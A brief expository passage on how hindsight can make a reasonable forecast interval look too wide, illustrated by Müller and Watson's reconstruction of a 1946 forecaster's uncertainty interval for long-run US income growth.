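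Hindsight can also make a reasonable interval look too wide. Müller and Watson calculated the interval a forecaster in 1946 would have given for US income growth over the next 46 years. After the Depression and the war, the 67 percent interval was 0.1 to 3.7 percent a year. Actual growth was 2.1 percent, and the calmer economy after 1946 would have justified an interval of only 1.3 to 2.4 percent. In 1946, though, many forecasters expected a return to the conditions of the 1930s, and the data available then couldn't rule it out.
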